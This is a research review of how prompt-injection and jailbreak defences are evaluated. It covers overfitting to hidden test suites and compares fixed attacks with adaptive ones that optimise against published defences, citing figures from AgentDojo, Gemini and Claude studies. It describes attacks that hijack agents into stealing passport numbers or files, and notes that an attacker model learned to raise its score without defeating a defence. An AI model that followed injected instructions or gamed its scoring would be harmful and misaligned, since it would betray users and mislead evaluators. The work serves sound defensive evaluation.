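### Fitting a defence to a hidden suite

Keeping the suite secret prevents developers from copying it into a blocklist, but they can still learn about it from their scores. Suppose a hidden suite contains $n$ messages, half attacks and half harmless, so a filter can't do well by blocking everything. A developer submits $k$ filters and learns the share of messages each one classifies correctly. The results below come from the general theory of data analysis, and applying them to safety suites is an inference.

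If the developer chooses all $k$ filters before seeing any score, reuse is cheap. A single score differs from the filter's true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that any of the $k$ scores is that far off is at most $k$ times as large. With 95% probability, every score is therefore within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. For 1,000 messages, this is 4.3 percentage points for one filter and 7.3 for 1,000 filters. The cost of asking $k$ questions is of order $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. The bound for a clean result grows similarly slowly, from $3/n$ to $(3+\ln k)/n$. A developer who tests 100 defences fixed in advance on 1,000 attacks, and picks one with no failures, can claim a success rate below about 0.76% instead of 0.3%.

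The guarantee fails if later filters depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a strategy that exploits this in machine learning competitions. In the filter example, the developer starts with $k$ useless filters, each of which blocks or allows a message according to an arbitrary code computed from its text. This amounts to a coin toss, so about half of the filters score above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those and combines them into a final filter by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages on the hidden labels, so the final filter's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

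With 1,000 random filters and 4,000 hidden messages, the final filter scores about 61% on the hidden messages but is right only half the time on new ones. If the developer had chosen all 1,001 filters in advance, their scores would all have been within 3.7 points of their true accuracy with 95% probability. The error is instead 11 points, even though only the last filter depends on earlier scores.

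The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 measurements. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept the measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data because the analyst had already used that data to choose the measurements.

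### Revealing less about the hidden suite

Using a new suite for every version is the safest remedy, but it requires $k$ times as many messages. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that adding random noise to each score reduces this to about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many. The noise hides the small lucky advantages that the majority vote exploits. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much the scores can depend on any single message, so a developer learns almost nothing about individual messages and can't fit a defence to them.

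Thresholdout, the reusable holdout method in the 2015 paper, reveals even less. Here it would work with a public suite and a hidden one:

1. It compares a defence's scores on the two suites.
2. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the public score, which tells the developer almost nothing about the hidden suite.
3. If the gap is larger, it reports the hidden score with added noise and deducts one from a budget $B$.
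4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of versions the method can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden suite, provided few of them overfit to the public one. In the simulation with random labels, it stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data, though with less strict settings than the proof requires. With the proof's explicit constants, keeping 1,000 scores accurate to within 5 percentage points with a budget of ten would take about 69 million hidden messages.

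Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits. So few score histories are possible that the calculation for fixed questions can cover all of them. For $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden messages, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 1,000 submissions, the explicit bound is still about 36 percentage points for 1,000 hidden messages and about 8 for 100,000.

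In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its worst-case bound. When Blum and Hardt tried a version of the majority-vote strategy on 4,000 hidden labels, the reported score stayed within the error expected from that many random guesses. But the Ladder assumes that each competitor uses one account, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

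The table compares how the required number of hidden messages grows with $k$ for a fixed accuracy, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| How the developer chooses versions | What the tester reports | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Exact scores | $\log k$ |
| After seeing earlier scores | Exact scores | $k$ |
| After seeing earlier scores | Scores with noise | $\sqrt{k}$ |
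| After seeing earlier scores, with at most $B$ overfitting to the public suite | Thresholdout answers | $\sqrt{B}\log k$ |
| After seeing earlier scores | Clear improvements only (Ladder) | $\log k$ |

### A limit on adaptive questions

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, prove that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ arbitrary adaptive questions from $n$ samples. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires data with many attributes, since a sample that covers nearly every possible item could be used to answer any question.

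Their proof constructs an analyst who uncovers the hidden sample one item at a time. The analyst asks roughly $n^2$ questions built from a code that was designed to trace pirated films and software to the customers who leaked them. Accurate answers to these questions reveal one item. Encryption prevents the answering method from using what the questions reveal about items outside its sample. The analyst then excludes the exposed item and repeats the process until almost the whole sample is known. The analyst can then easily ask a question for which the sample gives the wrong answer.

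*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about $n^2$ questions, which nearly matches what the noisy method can handle. For 1,000 hidden messages, that is roughly a million questions, ignoring constants. A team that submits a few hundred versions by hand is far below this limit, but an automated search that requests a score after every small change could reach it. The Ladder avoids the limit because it only has to score the best version so far accurately, not every version.

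### From reused samples to data streams

Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, use this limit to show how much more memory a streaming algorithm may need when its input depends on its earlier answers. Such an algorithm reads a long sequence one item at a time, with too little memory to store it, and must answer questions as it goes.

In their problem, the first $n$ items are data and the later ones encode questions about the data, such as what fraction has a certain property. If the sequence is fixed, the algorithm can keep a small random sample of the data and answer every question from it. The sample is then like a suite used to answer questions chosen in advance. An adaptive adversary can use the answers to learn what is in the sample, then ask about a property for which the sample is misleading.

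Kaplan and colleagues prove by contradiction that no other algorithm with little memory would do better. They suppose that a better one exists and draw its data at random from some distribution. The algorithm stores far less than the full data, so its answers can't closely fit those particular items. Answers that are accurate for the data must therefore also be accurate for the distribution. The algorithm could then answer more than $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ samples, which Steinke and Ullman rule out for methods that use only their own sample.

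The questions in the stream could still reveal something about items outside the sample, so the construction encrypts the questions. The algorithm has too little memory to break this encryption, so the construction doesn't need Hardt and Ullman's assumption about one-way functions. For every $w$, this gives a problem that requires at least $w$ units of memory against an adaptive adversary but only on the order of $\log^2 w$ against an oblivious one. If $w$ is a million, $\log_2^2 w$ is about 400.

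Adaptive adversaries can also do more damage than non-adaptive ones when corrupting the data itself, which could happen if a developer built a suite from logged traffic. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners who estimate a distribution from samples to which an adversary has added points. It constructs a class of distributions that a learner can estimate if the adversary chooses the source of the extra points in advance, but not if the adversary sees the sample first. The example is somewhat contrived and needs infinitely many possible values. For finite domains, earlier work cited in the paper shows that drawing a larger dataset and keeping a random subset can protect against the adaptive adversary for a broad range of tasks.

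### A photo contest with little overfitting

Reuse often does less harm than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, in which about 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to predict the quality of photos. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test photos and the final ranking used 8,400 others. On a yes-or-no test with 3,600 items, the majority-vote strategy would have gained about 15 percentage points from 1,785 submissions. But the 50 leading submissions in the contest generally did slightly worse on the public photos than on the private ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do better on the public photos. Random splitting of the photos could explain the difference.

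This was one contest, more than a decade ago. Dwork and colleagues noted in 2014 that Kaggle's final tests frequently revealed significant overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless because participants only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best. These participants behave as if the Ladder were in place, even when the platform reports every score. Developers who use a safety suite in this way may also overfit little, but a program that responds to every tiny change in the score lacks this protection.

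The photo contest also differs from an attack because its public and private photos were random parts of the same collection, and nobody selected the private ones to defeat the leading models. Suppose a deterministic filter lets through 1% of attacks both on a heavily reused suite and on a new sample from the same distribution. The developer has not overfitted, and 1% is an accurate estimate for that distribution. But an attacker who finds one attack that gets through can keep sending it with a 100% success rate.

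## Attack success before and after the attacker optimises against the defence

Several experiments since 2025 have compared the success rate of a fixed set of attacks with that of attackers who can revise their attempts against the system under test. Success rates were higher with revision, by about 5 to more than 70 percentage points. Part of that variation comes from the models and defences, but much of it comes from how strong the fixed and revised attacks were.

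### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences whose developers had mostly reported near-zero attack success. They tested eight of the defences in AgentDojo, an open-source environment where an agent does office tasks with tools such as email, while instructions hidden in its data tell it to do something else. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard injection template.

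The tuned attack in AgentDojo was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new injections using earlier attempts, the target's responses and a second model's scores for how close each attempt had come. The search stopped after 800 queries on a case. For the other four defences, the team trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Each case had 32 sessions of five rounds, and in each round the model tried an attack and received the response and a score. The team also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. They checked the successes by hand because the attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without defeating the defence.

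| Defence | How it works | Fixed template | Tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off retrieved text with special tokens | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 0–35% | 75–99% |
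| PIGuard | Detector | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 0–23% | 71–95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | – | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret key | – | Over 80% |

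The ranges cover four base models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is a version of Llama. The last four defences have no figure for the template because the template is part of AgentDojo.

The headline claim of more than 90% success against most defences fits the highest attack success rate against each one. Attacks reach 90% or more against ten of the twelve defences on at least one model. Attack success against PIGuard peaks at 71%, but an agent running on Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Data Sentinel's figure instead measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. An undefended model was about as accurate, so the defence had little effect.

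Nasr and colleagues quote fixed-attack success as low as 1% against Spotlighting. That figure matches the result on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, the same template succeeded 28% of the time. The 95% success rate against MELON matches the result for an attacker with full knowledge of how MELON works. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

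The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the fixed test could not show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result six months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

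### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They did not know whether a defence was in place.

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search, whose results varied a lot from run to run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

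Participants beat every challenge, but the success rate per submission was far below 100%. With MELON in place, it ranged from 0.0% (which must be rounded) to 2.4% across six models. These rates are a poor guide to a defence's effect, because participants put different amounts of effort into each challenge and the scoring rewarded short injections, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and only 9.3% without it, though PromptGuard probably did not help the attackers.

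### New models tested with old attacks

A developer may also want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's answer changed when it stopped reusing old attacks.

In tests on Gemini, the attacker tries to make the model send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker through an email or calendar function. The attacker can't see the user's conversation, so one injection has to work across many conversations. Three automated methods search for such injections. TAP sees only the model's output, while Actor-Critic and Beam Search also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

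The team used these methods against Gemini 2.0 and trained Gemini 2.5 on the kinds of attacks they produced. It then replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, down from 92% on Gemini 2.0.

The improvement looked smaller when the team reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. TAP's success fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Across three methods and two scenarios, success fell by 47 points on average, compared with 74 points in the replay. Beam Search lost almost all of its success, so someone who tested only with that method would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was nearly immune.

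The replay covered five tools and three kinds of private data, while the new searches targeted passport numbers through two functions. Calendar functions were missing from the training data, which may have made the passport scenario easier to attack. But the replay's five tools were missing too, so unfamiliar tools alone can't explain the difference in attack success. The replayed injections probably resembled the training attacks more closely than the new ones did. All these figures are for the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

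The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported the same pattern in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers write attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. On tasks the red-teamers had not used, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

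The Gemini and Claude tests both applied the final injection unchanged to new cases. CAISI's 81% success rate therefore came from an oblivious attack tuned on the system under test, so such an attack can work even against a language model that samples its replies.

Tests with old attacks can rank models in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on the same 1,024 tasks, first with an existing injection and then with an attacker who could make and revise up to 64 attempts.

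| Model | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

Sonnet 5 failed about four times as often as GPT-5.5 on the original injections, but less than half as often as GPT-5.5 after the attacker revised them. Attacks that changed something in an application, rather than only the agent's answer, succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% of the time against GPT-5.5.

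### When tuning on the defence makes an attack worse

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closer to isolating how much an attacker gains from seeing the defence. They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each with all three search methods. In one condition, they ran the search against the undefended model and then tried the resulting injections on the defended one. In the other, they ran the search against the defended model from the start. This gives 24 pairs of success rates, all for stealing a passport number through the calendar.

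Searching against the defended model did better in 15 pairs, equally well in one and worse in eight. The average success rate rose from 36% to 41%. The table gives the highest rate among the three methods for each defence.

| Defence | Tuned without the defence | Tuned with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
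| Warning placed after retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two of the eight declines are negligible, from 0.2% to 0%, a difference of one success in 500. The other six range from 13 to 63 percentage points and occur against paraphrasing, the filter for improbable text and the classifier that sees retrieved text. The largest is for Actor-Critic against that classifier, where success fell from 68.2% to 5.0%, even though the search behind the lower figure used about twice as many queries.

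These results do not contradict the inequality between the worst fixed list and the best reacting attacker, because a real search can get stuck. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without removing the weakness. A search improves an injection by comparing two failed attempts to see which came closer to succeeding. If a classifier blocks both, or a paraphrase scrambles them unpredictably, the comparison provides little information. Feedback from the undefended model is clearer, and an injection found that way may also get past the defence.

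Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem gradient obfuscation. For more than a decade they have looked for small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. Their search algorithms follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's output. Some defences made the gradient useless, but changes that fooled the classifier still existed, so a weak search failed and the defence looked strong. One recommended check is to try attacks developed on an undefended model, as Shi and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues recount that simple variants of known attacks regularly broke published image defences. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures did not help for long, but producing new alterations throughout training gave real protection against that type of alteration.

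Searching for attacks is harder in text than in images, because changing a word can alter a model's behaviour abruptly. Human attackers therefore still matter for language models, whereas simple algorithms did better than people against image defences.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, also sometimes finds that these succeed less often than a fixed template. This happens mostly with weak defences, where a blunt command works better than a subtle one. The benchmark also requires the attacker to report a newly written injection, even if one of the starting examples worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked best. In the Gemini experiment, success rates average 55% for injections tuned without the defence and 56% for those tuned with it. If the attacker could choose the better of these two conditions for each defence, the average would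 be 66%.

### A smaller rise with stronger fixed attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences in AgentDojo on two small base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each defence, they compared the most successful of five fixed attacks with the most successful of six tuned ones. With tuned attacks, the average success rate across the seven defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen and by 11.5 points on Llama. The average increase over both models was 15.8 points.

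Results varied widely around the average. The highest rate rose from 5.7% to 50% against PIGuard on Qwen but stayed at 10% against Prompt Sandwiching on Llama.

Nasr and colleagues tested many of the same defences in the same environment. In their table, attack success against the seven defences added to a base model averages 11% for the template and 83% for the search, a rise of 72 points. Several differences between the studies could explain why He and colleagues found a much smaller rise.

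They had reserved five types of attack that worked comparatively well on undefended models, and counted the most successful of the five against each defence. These fixed attacks were stronger than the single template that Nasr and colleagues used for every defence.

The tuned attacks in He et al. were probably weaker than those in Nasr et al. The searches with a stated limit allowed 80 to 260 queries per case, compared with 800 in Nasr et al. Most of the attacking models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Nasr et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time. He et al. assume in principle that the attacker knows how the defence works, but the target description they print for one of the searches doesn't include that information.

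The target models may also have been too limited to carry out some of the attacks. With no attack and no defence, the Llama model completed only 48.5% of its users' tasks. An agent that often fails at its user's tasks will probably also fail at some of the attacker's. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking this incapacity for security.

### What else changes between the two tests

Tuning an attack can raise its success rate even when there is no defence to adapt to, though the increase is often treated as the effect of adapting to one. In the results of Nasr and colleagues, average success without an added defence rises from 18% to 93%, or 75 points, slightly more than the 72-point increase with a defence. Most of the increase with a defence therefore reflects the difference between a weak template and a powerful search. In the results of He and colleagues, the highest rate rises by about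 8 points without a defence and 16 with one, so perhaps half of the increase with a defence has to do with the defences.

The comparisons differ in other ways too:

| Comparison | Fixed attack | Tuned attack | Same cases? | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, seven added defences | One template | Search with up to 800 queries per case | Yes | 11% → 83% |
| CAISI | Strongest existing attack | Strongest attack by red-teamers | Yes | 11% → 81% |
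| He and colleagues, seven defences | Best of five | Best of six searches | No | 17% → 33% |
| Shi and colleagues, eight defences | Search without the defence | Search with the defence | Yes | 36% → 41% |

In most of these comparisons, the tuned attack gets more computing power, more attempts and more information. For example, Nasr and colleagues' search against the detectors used the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. Only the comparison by Shi and colleagues uses the same search methods on both sides, and even there the number of queries varies. It also has by far the smallest increase in attack success, partly because its baseline injections had already been optimised by a search on the same model, and partly because some of the searches got stuck.

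He and colleagues also ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the tuned ones on only 40, because each tuned attack takes a lot of compute. They chose the 40 from cases where at least one of six other fixed attacks had succeeded against the undefended model. This selection makes the tuned attacks look stronger than they would on all 420.

Under the selection rule, an attacker who sent all six of those fixed attacks would have beaten the undefended model in all 40 cases. The most successful search beat undefended Qwen in 23 of them. The comparison is unfair because the cases were chosen to suit the six attacks, but it shows that the searches missed attacks that were known to work.

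Reporting the highest success rate also inflates results more for the smaller sample. Suppose that every attack, fixed or tuned, has a true success rate of 20% and that the results are independent. The highest of five observed rates on 420 cases would average about 22%, and the highest of six on 40 cases about 28%, a gap of about 6 points between equally good attacks. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because attacks tend to succeed on the same cases.

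*BrowseSafe++* uses the same 1,024 tasks throughout, so differences between tasks don't affect the comparison. But the original injection gets one attempt and the revised ones get up to 63 more, so the paper's figures combine the effect of revising the injection with the effect of extra attempts.

### Defences that held in their tests

He and colleagues also present their own defence, RETA, which kept the success rate of every tuned attack below 10%. RETA trains a model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the action follows from the user's request. The attacker can reword the retrieved text, where most other defences look for signs of an injection, but not the user's request.

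The training attacks come from another model that learns to attack the undefended agent. In an early trial, this attacker kept returning to two templates that worked. Training on its attacks gave no general protection, and the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues therefore also reward the attacker for using strategies that differ from its earlier ones.

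Under the most successful search, a Qwen model trained only on fixed attacks still failed in 50% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model. Training on the varied attacks reduced the failure rate to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning step and a reward for completing the user's task reduced it to 7.5%. On Llama, no attack succeeded against RETA more than 5% of the time.

The 7.5% figure is three successes in 40 cases. If those were a random sample of similar cases, the true rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. Protection also came with lower task completion. Under the tuned attacks, Qwen with RETA completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly identified an instruction as untrusted in its reasoning, then carried it out anyway.

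He and colleagues chose both the defence and the attacks that tested it. The twelve earlier defences had also done well in their developers' tests, until other researchers used stronger attacks. RETA's evaluation is more demanding than most of those were, but nobody has yet reported testing RETA with a search as powerful as the one Nasr and colleagues used. Its results show that six particular attacks, with modest budgets, rarely succeeded.

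Another defence, Progent, did better against an attack designed for it than against the standard one. Progent controls an agent's tool use from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a handmade attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The handmade attack was a single template that wasn't refined by search, so the result is little evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

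Newer commercial systems also appear harder to break with few queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 3.6, with its built-in safeguards, on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. An existing attack broke two scenarios, and a tuned one broke six within 25 queries. In 2025, the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence had needed 13 queries or fewer in at least half of the scenarios. The attacking programs were different, which may explain part of the gap. The 2026 paper also finds that defenders' resistance falls as the attacking model gets stronger, and that attackers do better when they can reuse successful strategies from earlier scenarios.

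## How much of the gap comes from attempts, feedback and memory

A live attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed attack and can learn from the earlier ones. The target may also retain those earlier tries. Most comparisons of fixed and live attacks change more than one of these factors at once. As *MT-JailBench* points out, one multi-turn attack may beat another because it uses better messages, chooses better what to try next, or searches for longer.

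### More tries at the same attack

If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. CAISI measured the effect of repetition on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its red-teamers attacked, using five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% with one try per task and 80% with 25 tries.

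The formula can't produce both averages from the same $p$. With $p=0.57$, it predicts that fewer than one task in a billion would survive 25 tries, but 20% did. For attacks to succeed on 80% of tasks within 25 tries, $p$ would have to be 0.06.

The tasks must have differed in difficulty. Success rates of 90%, 85%, 80%, 30% and 0%, for example, would produce both averages, because attacks on the first four tasks would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries and attacks on the fifth never would. CAISI did find large differences between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script but rarely carried out the file theft.

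In general, if task $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and the average over $m$ tasks is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

because the curve flattens as $p$ rises. An average $p$ therefore overstates what repetition achieves whenever the tasks are unequal.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out how large this effect is when many requests are very hard, using records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that all $k$ tries fail shrinks exponentially with $k$. Averaged over the requests, that chance usually shrinks only like $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average shrinks this way exactly when the density of the requests' success probabilities $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$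 near zero.

In the simplest case, attack success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. On average, a share $1/(k+1)$ of the requests remains unbroken after $k$ tries, so 10% remain after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every request had a success probability of 50%, only 0.2% would remain after nine. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the slower pattern because it had no very hard requests. Attackers broke it on all 159 requests within their budget.

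### From 100 tries to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the results of tests that would be too expensive to run. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ describes how many requests are close to impossible, with a small $\alpha$ meaning many. If a share $A_n$ of requests gives way within $n$ tries, the predicted share for a larger number $N$ is

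$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and 60% of requests broken within 100 tries, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 80%.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the repetition formula gave an average error of 12 points. That method assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. But if a request has a 0.5% chance of success per try, the chance that every try fails is 61% over 100 tries and less than 1% over 1,000.

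The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse with one try than a model trained to write attacks. The random attack was ahead by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

A Beta distribution of success probabilities implies that every request eventually succeeds if tried enough times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found instead that some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many never succeeded in 100. Its model therefore adds a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero, which caps the attacker's success rate. A hundred failures are weak evidence for such a cap, because a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per try would still fail all 100 tries 90% of the time.

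### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a billion queries a day can fail often even if it almost never fails on any one query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). When Llama 3.1 8B always output the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

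Some of these successes may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 answers, even if the model never failed. Nguyen and colleagues also ask whether repeated sampling reveals harmful answers that the model usually suppresses, or only produces garbled text that the judge mistakes for harmful answers. In their test, the judge flagged at least one of the first 100 answers for half of the requests, and an informal manual review put the share at 42%. Most of those successes therefore seem to have been real.

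Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives such answers more often, then correct for the change with importance weighting. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights.

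Jones and colleagues forecast how the failure probability of the riskiest query rises with the number of queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest estimates, relating $\ln n$ to $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability that about one query in $n$ exceeds. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. If $p$ is 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000, the factor is 2/3, and the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 and 13% for 100,000.

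The method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the estimates. Jones and colleagues also used it to decide whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget should buy many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from a better one. Its forecasts were right about the better option in 63% of cases, and in 79% of those where the two options differed by a factor of more than 100. Always picking the option that won more often overall would have been right 54% of the time.

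All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Let $F(\tau)$ be the probability that a random query has a failure probability of at most $\tau$. If $n$ queries are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The sample is useful when the same $F$ applies to every future query. But an attacker who reads the replies uses them to choose later queries, so $F$ changes during the attack. Suppose one query in a million from the tested distribution reliably breaks the model. A thousand draws then have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. If an early reply leads the attacker to a style of request in which one query in 100 works, a thousand queries in that style will almost certainly include a success. If the tested sample contains no example of that style, no curve fitted to it could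 predict this result.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and leave such shifts to later work. Angell and colleagues tested their own forecasts by randomly splitting one set of 7,725 queries, so both parts came from the same distribution. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none written to defeat the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An attacker who rewords a refused request may therefore gain far more than one who repeats it.

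### The same number of tries, with and without feedback

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries. They built 21 scenarios in which a language model does a task while an attacker controls part of its input. In one, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. In another, the model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers.

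Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five contests per scenario, for a total of 945. A contest ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds. After each round, the attacker saw the defender's reply and feedback from an automatic check, while the defender started the next round with no memory of earlier ones. The models had no real tools, so a success meant that the defender produced a forbidden output, such as the password or an acceptance, not that it completed an action.

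The table gives the attack success rate against each defender if scoring stops at an earlier round of the same contests.

| Last round scored | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
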